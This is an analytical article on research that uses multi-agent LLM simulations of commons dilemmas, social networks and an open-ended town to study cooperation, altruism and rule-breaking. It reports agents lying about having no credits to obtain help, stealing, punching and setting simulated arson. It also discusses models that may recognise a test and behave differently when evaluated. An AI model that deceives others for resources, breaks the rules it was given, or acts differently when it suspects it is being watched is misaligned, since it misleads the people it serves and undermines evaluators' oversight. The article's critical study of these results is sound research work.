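These models are now old, but the experiments Piatti and colleagues ran to explain the results are still useful. When they removed the discussions for the four most successful models, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level. Discussion could help by letting agents make promises and complain about anyone who breaks them. It could also help by letting an agent that calculates the limit correctly tell the other four.

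In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a norm before a newcomer joined them. The newcomer was prompted to maximise its own profit and to be indifferent to the others' welfare. The number of runs that lasted the full 12 months fell from 8 of 15 (53.3%) to 5 of 15 (33.3%). In one run, the newcomer took a large amount at first but reduced its catch after the others discussed the limit with it. A dictator game could not have shown this response to social pressure. The newcomer's initial greed, however, is weak evidence about GPT-4o's values, because the prompt assigned it.

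### When poor arithmetic looks like greed

Some of the least successful models may have been trying to be fair. Claude 3 Haiku's agents exhausted the resource in the first month of every run, but they divided it almost equally, scoring 91 on a scale where 100 means perfect equality. That would happen if every agent took an equal share of the whole stock. Five fishers sharing 100 tons, for example, would take 20 tons each and empty the lake. The same rule would make an agent look fair when dividing $10 but greedy here, because some fish must be left to reproduce.

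Piatti and colleagues tested separately whether the models understood the rules, with 150 problems for each skill. Accuracy in calculating the sustainable limit, when a model was told that everyone would take the same amount, explained 76% of the variation in survival time between models. Accuracy explained 82% when the model had to form its own belief about what the others would take. These are correlations, and models that are better at arithmetic also differ in other parts of their training. The results still support Piatti and colleagues' view that most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of what they took.

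A third test, in which the models chose a harvest without any group discussion, predicted survival even better, accounting for 92% of the variation. Even the best models made a sustainable choice at most 30% of the time. This test is harder to interpret because a model could do badly on it through either greed or confusion.

The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory, based on what philosophers call universalisation, which means judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. The sentence told agents that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Survival time rose by four months on average. However, the stated amount was the sustainable limit, so the sentence gave agents a moral consideration and also spared them from calculating the limit themselves. To tell which helped, an experimenter could give some agents only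 the limit and ask others only what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

Researchers can also isolate competence by removing the other agents. Suppose one agent has its own lake, which holds up to 20 tons of fish, a fifth of the original, and the fish double by the same rule. The agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If it tries to take 12 a month, the lake holds 16 tons in the second month and 8 in the third, and is then empty. There is nobody else to harm, and even a completely selfish agent would do better in the long run by limiting its catch to 10 tons. An agent that ruins its own lake has probably made a mistake, and researchers should not treat its overfishing in a group as evidence of greed.

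The way an agent structures its reasoning can also affect how well it cooperates. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had agents play GovSim without communicating. In one format, each agent predicted what the others would do and chose the best response. In another, it worked out whether anyone had already divided the resource and what the task required of the team. The total catch was 207 with the first format and 400 with the second. The payoffs were the same, so the low catch with the first format can't simply be due to a stable lack of concern for others. But the second format's instructions describe dividing a rival resource into separate shares as the way to handle it, so the agents may have done better partly because they followed that advice.

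### When a model knows the limit and exceeds it

Arithmetic doesn't explain every collapse. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. After each round, whatever they left in the pool doubled, up to a maximum of $120. The agents could not talk to each other. In the basic version, all four had equal power and could take up to $30 each. In the second version, one agent was a boss who chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. In the third, the last player was a king who could take everything that remained.

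| Model | Runs that lasted 12 rounds: equal power | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o lasted the full period in only 53.3% of Piatti and colleagues' runs, so the better results in the equal-power column must be due at least partly to differences between the simulations, rather than to models having learned to manage a commons since 2024. One difference is that each of Borah's agents earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left in the pool. Taking $3 therefore earned an agent $1 but reduced its share of the pool by 75 cents, a net gain of only 25 cents. The agents in GovSim earned nothing directly from the fish they left in the lake.

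Borah also gave six models written tests of the skills they needed. GPT-4o mini identified a sustainable amount in all 50 questions that asked for one. But as king, it took an average of 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed in the first round of every run. All six models scored between 92% and 96% on questions that asked them to choose between taking everything at once and a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds.

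This king wasn't acting in its own interest, either. Suppose the other three players take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes it all earns $25 and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns $5 plus a quarter of the remaining $60, or $20 in total. The pool then recovers, and over 12 rounds the king can earn $240. GPT-4o mini could solve such problems when Borah asked about them directly, but it didn't act on the answer when it was playing. This resembles GPT-4's failure to use its own predictions about a partner who alternated between two options. The king's behavior could also be greed that disregards the future, but the collapse alone isn't enough evidence to show that.

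The behavior of the more successful kings is also ambiguous. Borah found that, in the runs that lasted 12 rounds, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last. Their prompt included the number of rounds remaining. A selfish king who could plan ahead would behave in much the same way, so surviving 12 rounds showed that these models could be patient, but not that they cared about the other players.

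### A reserve that selfish agents should have preserved

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how self-interested agents would act and compared the models' behavior with that. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3) acted as electricity users with a shared reserve. The researchers instructed each agent to maintain its own supply for as long as the run lasted, and warned that drawing the reserve down heavily could reduce future capacity for the whole group. The agents could not communicate.

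Together, the agents needed 11 kWh per round from the reserve. The researchers varied only how quickly the reserve recovered. When it could replace 11 kWh or more, all three models kept it healthy or very nearly so. When it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, the agents had effectively emptied it by the end of the 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. At first, the shortfall was about 1.8 kWh per round, which the agents could have covered if each had cut its nightly use of 10 kWh by less than 0.5 kWh.

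The benchmark agents valued only their own supply. They preserved the reserve when they valued each round 95% as much as the one before it, but drained it when they valued it 90% as much. The models' results were similar to those of the less patient agents. Self-interest alone therefore can't explain the collapse, since the more patient agents were also self-interested and preserved the reserve.

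Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, partial understanding of how the reserve recovers, or failure to coordinate could produce this pattern. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but not for the other two models. The experiment is also weak evidence of what the models would value by default, because the prompt gave them a selfish goal.

The conditions with fast recovery served as a check that the prompt itself did not cause the depletion. If the test had included only those conditions, all three models would have looked like responsible users of a shared resource, just as the learning agents in Leibo and colleagues' study seemed peaceful where apples were plentiful.

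### The same survival rate from opposite choices

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3, on a version of GovSim's fishing lake. Each of the five agents needed 7 tons of fish a month and had to leave the group permanently if its catch and savings fell short. When the lake could supply 50 tons a month, more than the 35 the group needed, the group still failed to last 12 months in 27.5% of runs. In 47.5% of runs, at least one agent starved or the group failed.

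Rehm then let the agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The share of runs that lasted 12 months without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In the harshest version, the lake's capacity fell until it could supply only 28 tons a month, enough for four of the five agents. The group then had to find food elsewhere, exile a member or let someone starve. Only 2.5% of groups with laws lasted 12 months without starvation. Two changes each raised this figure to 27.5%, or 11 of 40 runs. When Rehm gave the agents more time to reason, all 11 successful groups reduced their membership. When he instead gave the group a treasury of 100 tons at the start, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Someone assessing how the agents treated each other would therefore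 judge the two sets of groups very differently, despite their identical survival rates.

A low survival rate is just as ambiguous, because a group that starves after refusing to expel anyone gets the same score as one that overfishes out of greed. Across all three levels of scarcity, agents often proposed laws that would exile a member, but the group passed only 1.6% of these laws when the preview named who would be exiled.

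Rehm also compared these votes by who stood to lose. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for laws they had written 85% of the time when the preview named another agent as the loser, and 3% of the time when it named them. This suggests that their reluctance came more from self-interest than from concern for their peers. Seven of the eight models differed in the same direction.

But the agents' self-interest also varied. In a separate experiment, Rehm kept the law and the state of the lake the same and added a short note to the prompt. Depending on the note, agents approved their own removal between 2.5% and 91% of the time. This was a static test of a choice that had arisen in the dynamic simulation. It held everything else constant and changed one thing at a time, which is hard to do while a simulation is running.

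### Ratings of intention in a social network

Zhou and colleagues built ProSim to study prosocial behaviour beyond dividing money or harvesting fish. It has 104 agents in a small-world network, in which most links are local but a few connect distant agents. Its six scenarios involve helping, donating, volunteering, cooperating, sharing information and recycling.

The agents read a description of a situation and rate how willing they would be to act, on a scale from 1 to 7, but they don't actually donate or volunteer. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave higher average ratings than the 54 people who completed the same tasks. This doesn't show that it would do more for others, because a high rating commits the agent to nothing. A simulation can therefore depend on self-report even if it has a network, many rounds and changing conditions.

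The ratings also partly reflect the characters that the models played. Each agent's prompt described its age, income, personality and traits such as empathy and altruism. For GPT-4o, the assigned level of altruism best predicted its ratings. This suggests that the model followed its persona and that the average rating depends on how altruistic the researchers made the characters.

In one ProSim task, an agent watches one player divide $30 with another. The agent can accept the division and receive $10, or give up part of its $10 to wipe out the first player's earnings. A selfish agent would never punish. DeepSeek-V3 punished unequal divisions frequently and largely ignored the cost, while Qwen 2.5 rarely punished. The GPT models came closest to people, who punished less when the division was fairer or when punishing cost more. Each agent made these choices in 60 separate trials with new players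 each time, so although the task belongs to a simulation framework, it is a series of static games in which no one can learn from the punishment.

The network matters in the last experiment, which used GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues told a fifth of the agents that they bore an unequal burden for the same prosocial task. In each of 30 rounds, the researchers activated a tenth of the network's links, and agents saw the latest ratings of the neighbours they were connected to. Each agent had about six neighbours, and so an average of roughly 0.6 active links per round. By the tenth round, most of the 104 agents reported a stronger sense of unfairness, including many who had not borne an unequal burden. Their willingness to help others fell over the same period.

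Zhou and colleagues conclude that perceived unfairness spread through the network and reduced prosocial behaviour. The two ratings moved in opposite directions, but both came from the same model, and agents that rated their treatment as unfair might have given low ratings to everything. Agents also saw their own previous ratings and those of their neighbours, so they could have lowered their ratings just to match their neighbours'. An experimenter could test this by lowering some agents' ratings for a reason unrelated to fairness, such as illness, and checking whether the decline spreads in the same way.

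### Moving house at the others' expense

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* measures actions rather than intentions. Its 225 agents live in a city with nine blocks, each with room for 50 residents, and can move to another block at each step. A resident's utility depends on the block's density ρ, which is the share of its places that are occupied:

u = 2ρ if ρ is at most 0.5

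u = 1.5 − ρ if ρ is above 0.5

Residents are happiest in a half-full block, and they prefer a block slightly over half full to one slightly under. The best outcome for the city is 25 residents in every block, which gives each resident a utility of 1, for a total of 225.

Consider an agent who moves from a block with 20 residents (a density of 0.4) to one with 25 (a density of 0.5). The effects are:

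- The mover's utility rises from 0.80 to 0.98, a gain of 0.18.
- The 19 residents left behind see theirs fall from 0.80 to 0.76, a total loss of 0.76.
- The 25 residents of the new block see theirs fall from 1.00 to 0.98, a total loss of 0.50.

The total falls by 1.08, so the others lose seven times as much as the mover gains. Because the simulation can calculate this for every move, researchers can classify each move by how it affects the mover and the city.

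The study compared six models, with and without a public message board where agents could post anonymously and like each other's posts. In the table, altruistic moves raise the city's total without benefiting the mover, and selfish moves lower the total without making the mover worse off. Each cell gives the result without the board, then the result with it.

| Model | Share of the best possible total | Altruistic moves | Selfish moves |
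|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.856 → 0.934 | 0.3% → 2.7% | 14.5% → 12.7% |
| o3-mini | 0.856 → 0.857 | 0% → 0% | 54.5% → 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.935 → 0.944 | 0% → 22.7% | 0% → 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 31.2% → 6.2% | 6.2% → 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 51.9% → 53.8% | 22.2% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.000 → 1.000 | 53.8% → 63.6% | 0% → 0% |

The study calls the first three models "adaptive egoists", which put themselves first but become more altruistic under social influence. It calls the other three "altruistic optimizers", which pursue the collective good even at a cost to themselves. (Some of the percentages may come from very few moves. Gemini's results without the board, for example, could come from as few as 13.)

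The label "egoist" fits o3-mini, since over half of its moves without the board were selfish, but not Qwen 2.5 7B, which made none. A third of Qwen's moves hurt both the mover and the city, so calling it an egoist seems to confuse error with greed, a problem that also affects the fishing simulations.

The effect of the message board is also less clear than the study suggests. The board hardly changed o3-mini's total, and DeepSeek-V3.1 made fewer altruistic moves with it. o1-mini improved the most, but a log of its first step without the board shows a total of 210.4, or 0.935 of the maximum, before the agents' moves had made the city much worse. With the board, o1-mini finished at almost the same level, and its most popular message, with 1,981 likes, urged residents to stay where they were. The board may have helped mainly by persuading agents not to move.

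A different prompt, to plan for the long term and consider how others would react, had nearly the same effect. With it, o1-mini reached 0.936 without a message board and made no selfish moves. This suggests that the model's apparent egoism was at least partly a failure to think ahead, although the study describes both types of model as insensitive to the detail of the prompts.

Foresight also complicates the evidence for altruism. In one log, a DeepSeek-R1 agent moved from a block with 26 residents to one with 23, and its own utility fell from 0.98 to 0.96. Total utility rose by 1.40, because residents of both blocks benefited. By the next step, the city had reached its best state, and the agent's utility was 1.00. The move is some evidence of concern for others, because a more selfish agent could have stayed put and hoped that someone else would move. But the agent gave up only 0.02 for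 one step before making a lasting gain.

In the main experiment, the prompt asked the agents to explain their choice by considering both their own reward and the collective one, so the results show how each model weighed two quantities it had been told to consider. A simpler prompt dropped this request, and about half of the moves by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were still altruistic, so the request alone did not create the difference between the models. But even the simpler prompt gave the formula for the collective reward, so no version tested whether an agent would consider its neighbours' welfare if the prompt didn't mention it.

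## Open-ended simulated societies

In an open-ended simulated society, agents talk in free text, choose their own projects and sometimes rewrite the rules. Researchers can calculate how many fish each agent should take from a simulated lake, but these societies have no known best outcome to compare the agents' behavior with. Researchers therefore have to decide which events to count and what those events reveal about the agents.

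Open-ended simulated societies began with *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Stanford researchers placed 25 agents in a virtual town called Smallville. Each agent kept a record of its experiences, scored them by importance and periodically drew broader conclusions from them. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), the agents made friends, met at a pub and, after a researcher suggested a Valentine's Day party, asked each other out. In 2024, Altera AI ran Project Sid, which put large populations of agents into Minecraft for four hours. The agents took on specialised roles, managed resources together and spread a religion. Each project used models from only one vendor, so neither could show how different companies' models behave in the same town or affect each other.

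*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared models from four companies over 15 days. The researchers work at Emergence AI, a New York company that builds agent systems for businesses.

### A town with crimes and elections

Akkil and colleagues made five copies of a town with more than 40 locations and placed ten agents in each copy. In four of the towns, every agent ran on the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town mixed all four models. The researchers chose these models partly for their low cost, and the developers have since released stronger ones. The version of Grok they used does not reason before it acts, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

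Each agent has an energy level that falls constantly, and the agent dies if the level reaches zero. To recharge, it has to go home and spend ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Every agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. Agents can also give each other credits or steal them.

Agents act through more than 120 tools, which let them walk somewhere, send a message, publish a blog post or run code. Many tools work only in certain places. Each agent also has three kinds of memory: a dated record of events, a diary, and a list of its relationships that includes how much it trusts each of the other agents.

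Any agent can propose a law, which passes if 70% of all agents support it. A separate language model, invisible to the agents, then carries it out. This model can amend the town's constitution, add a tool, create an agent or delete one.

Akkil and colleagues report that explicit rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The prompt described violence as criminal and theft as illegal, and the arson tool's description called arson an extreme criminal act. But the prompt and original constitution, as reproduced in the appendix, do not forbid deception or hoarding, so an agent that lied about its wealth was not clearly breaking a rule.

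### Survival, crime and votes in five worlds

A crime in the table is a successful punch, theft or arson. Euronews (2026) reported the totals for Grok and GPT-5-mini, and Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, a Bosnian news report, gave the total for Gemini.

| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
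| Grok | 0 of 10 (all dead within 4 days) | 183 | Few proposals, high approval | 0 |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 237 | The most votes of any world, about 55% in favour | 15 |

(The total for the mixed world seems to include at least one threat, which is not a crime by this definition.)

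Akkil and colleagues describe the Claude world as a stable deliberative government. However, their index of eleven measures counts approval above 85% as rubber-stamping, and Claude's agents approved 98% of the time even though the prompt told them not to vote for everything. The voting procedure may have inflated this figure. A proposer automatically counts as a supporter, so six more votes are enough to pass a law. If voting ends then, up to three opponents who have not yet voted never appear in the record. Someone would have to read the debates, not just the approval rate, to tell whether the agents debated their laws seriously.

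The Claude world also had the most confirmed lies. Its agents told others that they had no credits and would shut down without help, when the town's ledger showed they had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such lies in the Claude world, seven in the mixed world, four in Grok's and three in Gemini's. But Grok's agents lived for only four days, so they told about as many lies per day as Claude's did. The 18 lies also came from only a few episodes, because a plea sent to five agents counted as five lies.

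### Deaths from violence or neglect

The crime rate does not explain why Grok's agents died, because Gemini's agents also committed about 46 crimes a day and all survived. Agents in this town die only if they run out of energy or are deleted by a vote, so violence cannot kill them directly.

Theft may have mattered more, because it takes the credits that agents need to recharge. Avaz reports 71 thefts in the Grok world, or about 18 a day. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* gives 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts for the Gemini world, which leaves about 65 thefts, or four a day. But theft only moves credits between agents, and the thieves should have been able to buy energy. All ten agents died, so some must have failed to earn credits or to spend the ones they had.

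At least one agent in the Grok world failed in this way. Mira had about 15 credits but kept announcing that it was dying and needed one more credit. Akkil and colleagues count this as deception, but Mira never bought the recharge that would have kept it alive, so confusion is at least as plausible an explanation as greed.

GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, but this is weak evidence about their values because they did little of anything. They died because they did not take the actions they needed to survive. Only 21% of the ordinary tools were used by three or more agents, compared with 73% in the Claude world. Researchers could test for incompetence by having an agent live in the town alone, as in the fishing simulations.

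An agent's mistake can also look like a lie. In the mixed world, the agents voted to create a new resident called Lux, and the town hall recorded the proposal as carried out, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent days preparing to welcome Lux. Akkil and colleagues list a claim that Lux existed among three confirmed cases of misinformation, although an agent that trusted the town hall's record could have believed the claim.

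### A prompt that both forbids and suggests violence

The prompt gave agents a reason to punch each other. Each agent had to maintain its "influence" as well as its energy, and the prompt listed ways to do so, such as getting a law passed or writing a good blog post. It also suggested asserting social dominance through physical interactions, such as punching and intimidation, though it added that physical violence was criminal. Punches seem to account for most of the crimes in the two most violent worlds: 106 of 183 in Grok's and, if Verdict's "physical conflicts" are punches, 507 of 683 in Gemini's.

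Security Boulevard's *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town* (2026) also points out that the agents had tools for acts that their instructions forbade. Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create moral dilemmas. Theft is a real dilemma in this town, because an agent without credits will eventually die. Arson is harder to justify, since it closes a building for four hours and doesn't obviously benefit the arsonist. The arson tool's description said to use it only if "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model could reasonably take this as an invitation to play a part in a drama, and it could behave differently if it suspected that the town was a test.

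The models' training data may also encourage conflict. James He, whose company Artificial Societies simulates human groups, told Shaastra that models learn from the internet, where people interact very differently than in real life. An agent that picks fights in a virtual town could be imitating the way people argue on forums.

Claude's agents received the same prompt and tools and did not punch anyone, so the invitation alone can't explain why the worlds differed. But the difference may have come from how the models interpreted contradictory instructions rather than from how much the agents cared about each other. Researchers could test this by removing punching from the list of ways to gain influence and describing arson without mentioning a character. If Gemini's agents still burned down the town, that would be much stronger evidence about the model.

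### Roles, memories and a single run

Each agent also had a role, and some roles encouraged trouble. The "conflict mediator" had to manufacture conflict, through physical confrontation if necessary. The intelligence specialist had to take what it could and use information as leverage, and the resource strategist could use its credits to destabilise rivals. The community anchor, by contrast, was meant to be the city's conscience.

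All ten roles appeared in every world, so they can't explain the differences between the four single-model worlds. They are a bigger problem in the mixed world, where each model played only two or three:

| Model | Roles in the mixed world |
|---|---|
| Claude | Risk researcher, community anchor |
| Gemini | Conflict mediator, resource strategist, behaviour analyst |
| Grok | Scientist, capability architect, intelligence specialist |
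| GPT-5-mini | Explorer, innovation leader |

Akkil and colleagues argue that behaviour depended on the model rather than the role. They cite the risk researcher, Kade, who broke the rules in 0.07% of its actions when Claude played it in the mixed world and in 3.6% when Grok played it in the Grok world. But Kade's neighbours also differed between the two worlds. The researchers could have separated the two effects by running the mixed world several times and giving the roles to different models each time.

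The agents' roles don't fully explain how often they broke the rules, either. In the mixed world, Gemini's conflict mediator broke the rules in 0.6% of its actions, while Gemini's resource strategist, Flora, did so in 7.8%. The researchers do not report whether each agent took on its role from the start, and many personas fail at that point.

The design of the agents' memory may have helped quarrels last. The program around the model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the harness, rebuilt the prompt every turn. The prompt included the agent's memories, a list of its relationships with a separate heading for tensions, and a "soul", where the agent could write core beliefs that overrode everything else in the prompt. Reading about a punch every turn would give an agent a constant reason to retaliate, which it might never do if it forgot the punch by the next day. Since all five worlds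 had the same kind of memory, the experiment can't show how much the memory design contributed.

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times, though they do not say exactly how many, and report figures from one representative run of each. They found that overall outcomes were consistent across runs, which makes it less likely that Grok's collapse was a fluke. But without figures from the other runs, readers cannot tell whether Gemini's agents usually commit 600 crimes or sometimes commit 60. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not support statistical claims about which models are better, and they ask readers to treat their broader observations as illustrations, not as causal claims about the models.

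### Whether the surrounding population changes an agent's values

The most important of these observations is what Akkil and colleagues call normative drift. They argue that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the agents around it, and they support this by comparing how often each model broke the rules in its own world and in the mixed one.

| Model | Share of actions that broke the rules: own world | Mixed world | Violations in the mixed world |
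|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

Grok changed the most. Its three agents committed ten violations in the mixed world, compared with the roughly 105 they would have committed at the rate in the Grok world. The change of roles could be part of the reason, because Grok no longer played the conflict mediator or the resource strategist, which had both joined in the violence on the first day of the Grok world. But the other agents probably mattered too. In the Grok world, an agent that punched another was often punched back, and fights escalated. If Grok's new neighbours did not hit back, the same first punch would have led to fewer later ones.

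Claude's change has attracted more attention, although it consists of three acts by one agent, Kade. Flora, played by Gemini, burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed world, and it had broken no rules in its 1,826 actions in the Claude world. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no violations.

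Chance could account for some of this difference. If Kade broke the rules in 3 of every 4,122 actions in every world, and each violation were independent of the others, it would have about a one-in-four chance of breaking none in 1,826 actions. The true chance would be higher, because the three violations were part of a single quarrel. But the other nine agents in the Claude world also committed no crimes, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

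A better explanation is that nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude world. Kade may have been willing to retaliate all along but had no reason to there. A tit-for-tat player also cooperates with some partners and defects against others without changing its strategy. Kade's thefts show that its behaviour depended on how others treated it, but they don't show that its values drifted.

The account of the mixed world's norms is also inconsistent. Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's improvement to a majority that rarely broke the rules, but elsewhere they describe Claude's agents as surrounded by a majority that often did. Their own figures support the first description. Flora and Mira, both played by Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations, or 91%. Kade was therefore responding to one very destructive neighbour, not adopting what most of the town did. (The figures for Flora are uncertain,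 since the study attributes 28 arsons to it in one place and 56 in another.)

Crime in the mixed world eventually levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues suggest could be a sign that the agents were becoming more restrained. Deaths could also explain it, because only three of the ten agents survived. Verdict reports that one agent voted to delete itself and its partner after both had turned to arson, and Avaz identifies the couple as Mira and Flora. If those two were gone, crime would have fallen even if no other agent had changed its behavior.

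In an interview with Shaastra, Akkil said that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. This could be imitation, but agents near each other also share the same circumstances. A fire at the library, for example, could provoke several agents to violence independently. Researchers could distinguish imitation from shared circumstances by making randomly chosen agents hug or punch someone and then tracking how the recipients behave.

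Researchers could test whether an agent's values had changed by copying Kade, with all its memories, from the mixed world into the peaceful Claude world. If Kade left its new neighbours alone, it had been retaliating against Flora, but if it began to steal from agents who had done nothing to it, its disposition would have changed. The experiment does not retrain the models, so any lasting change would have to be in the agent's notes or the data the program stored for it. Erasing those records should undo the change.

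The weaker conclusion is still useful to a company that deploys agents. A test among peaceful agents would not have revealed that Kade steals when someone burns its home, and such a theft harms the victim whether or not Kade's values have drifted.

### The developer's own solution

Emergence AI draws a much stronger conclusion than its experiment supports. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Verdict that no amount of model-level guardrails will prevent such systems from becoming unpredictable over time. Verdict also reports that he advocates a "neuroformal" approach, which combines neural networks with formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a system stays within set limits). The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since its *Building verified autonomy for mission-critical enterprise systems* advertises "formally verified" networks of agents.

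This interest does not make the results wrong, and the researchers have released their prompts and logs so that others can check them. But the experiment did not compare worlds with and without the proposed safeguards. One of its results also contradicts Nitta's claim, because Claude's agents committed no crimes in 15 days with only model-level guardrails and a prompt to stop them. A program that checks each action before it happens could have blocked every punch, theft and arson. It would have had more trouble stopping agents from lying about their credits, because they lied in ordinary messages.

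### What a long simulation can reveal

According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction*, the researchers believe the models were inclined to commit crimes partly because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. That explanation does not fit the Grok world, where an agent threw the first punch within hours and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. Akkil and colleagues also found that the outcome of each world was essentially settled within a week, so a much shorter test would have revealed most of the differences between the models.

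The lies in the Claude world are a better argument for long tests. The language model that screened the logs flagged nothing there in the first nine days, then flagged 29 actions, including the 18 confirmed lies. The other 11 were part of experiments in which agents openly planned to spread false claims and see who believed them. An evaluator who stopped after a week would have reported no crime or deception. The agents might have become less honest over time, or they might have begun to lie only when credits ran short.

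Nobody had to think of this lie in advance, whereas an economic game can only reveal harms that its designer has made possible. The open-ended world also let agents form alliances that no one had assigned to them. Flora and Mira became a couple and then burned buildings, while Kade and Lovely cited each other's work in a series of research papers. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed trades in all five worlds, and the recipient later refunded one of them. A questionnaire about bribery would have measured agents' willingness to make such offers, but not how rarely they completed the trades.

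Adam Binksmith, a co-founder of the non-profit AI Digest, makes modest claims about what this kind of observation can establish. His simulation, AI Village, has 15 agents with access to the real internet and had been running for 435 days by June 2026. He told the magazine Shaastra that it resembles an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study, and Shaastra notes that it is not a controlled experiment. Researchers can describe unfamiliar behavior in such a simulation and then look for a way to test what causes it.

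The false pleas for credits would be easy to test this way. An experimenter could give an agent either no credits or five, place it next to a neighbour with credits to spare, and ask it to write one message. Repeating this at different energy levels would show whether the agent lies only when it is close to death. The 15-day simulation could not establish this because the agents' energy, credits and relationships all changed at once.

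## When the model recognises the game or suspects a simulation

A language model that gives away half of $10 was probably trained on many descriptions of people doing the same. It may also recognise the prompt as a dictator game, or suspect that it is being tested. Each of these possibilities weakens a different conclusion that researchers might draw from the model's choice.

| What has happened | How it could change behaviour | Conclusion it weakens |
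|---|---|---|
| The model has read about the experiment | It repeats the usual result, perhaps without identifying the game | The choice reflects a disposition that also applies to unfamiliar situations |
| The model identifies the game from the prompt | It applies a strategy or finding it associates with that game | It would choose the same way if the same payoffs arose in ordinary work |
| The model believes it is being tested | It behaves better to make a good impression, or worse because nothing real is at stake | It would behave the same way after deployment |

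Researchers call it contamination or data leakage when a model has already been exposed to an experiment, and evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. A model can recognise a prisoner's dilemma in a real price negotiation between two companies' agents, for example, without suspecting a test. It can also suspect that a simulated town is a test even if it has never read about that town.

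Contamination alone does not discredit a result. A person who learned to share from children's books can still value sharing, and a model also has to learn its dispositions from something. The problem arises when the behaviour is tied to the experiment. If a model shares equally only when a prompt resembles a dictator game, that result is little help in predicting what it will do elsewhere.

### Disguised games and changed payoffs

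The simplest precaution is not to name the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) called the two choices blue and yellow and never mentioned prisons or crime. But the prompt gave payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 points, and a model that has seen many payoff tables could identify the game from the numbers.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) tried to make remembered results less useful by varying how uncertain the end of each match was and adding a player that moved at random. The models remained competitive in every version, so they were probably not replaying a memorised sequence of moves. They could still have relied on general advice about repeated games, which also covers noisy and open-ended matches.

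Changing the payoffs is a stronger test, because memory and the payoffs can then favour different choices. Bin Tareaf did this with the version of the ultimatum game in which refusing an offer earned 40 points. He gave 12 models the same schedule of offers, from 10 to 50 points. Only one model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, set its threshold for accepting offers to match the payoffs. It refused offers of up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two models moved their thresholds only part of the way towards 40, and two moved them in the wrong direction. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, including offers of 10. That fits neither the payoffs nor the human habit of refusing low offers, so a model that ignores the payoffs is not necessarily following a remembered experiment.

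Bin Tareaf also changed the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always earned more than defecting. Qwen3 32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of the final rounds. Last-round defection is a familiar result in the ordinary game, where it earns more than cooperating. Here it lowered the model's score, so self-interest can't explain it. The model was probably repeating a pattern it remembered from the ordinary game.

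Asking a model directly whether it recognises a game is less informative. Bin Tareaf asked his models this in a separate session, and their answers did not predict how they behaved. A model may be able to name the prisoner's dilemma without using what it has read about the game when it plays.

### Blinded and unblinded prompts in the centipede game

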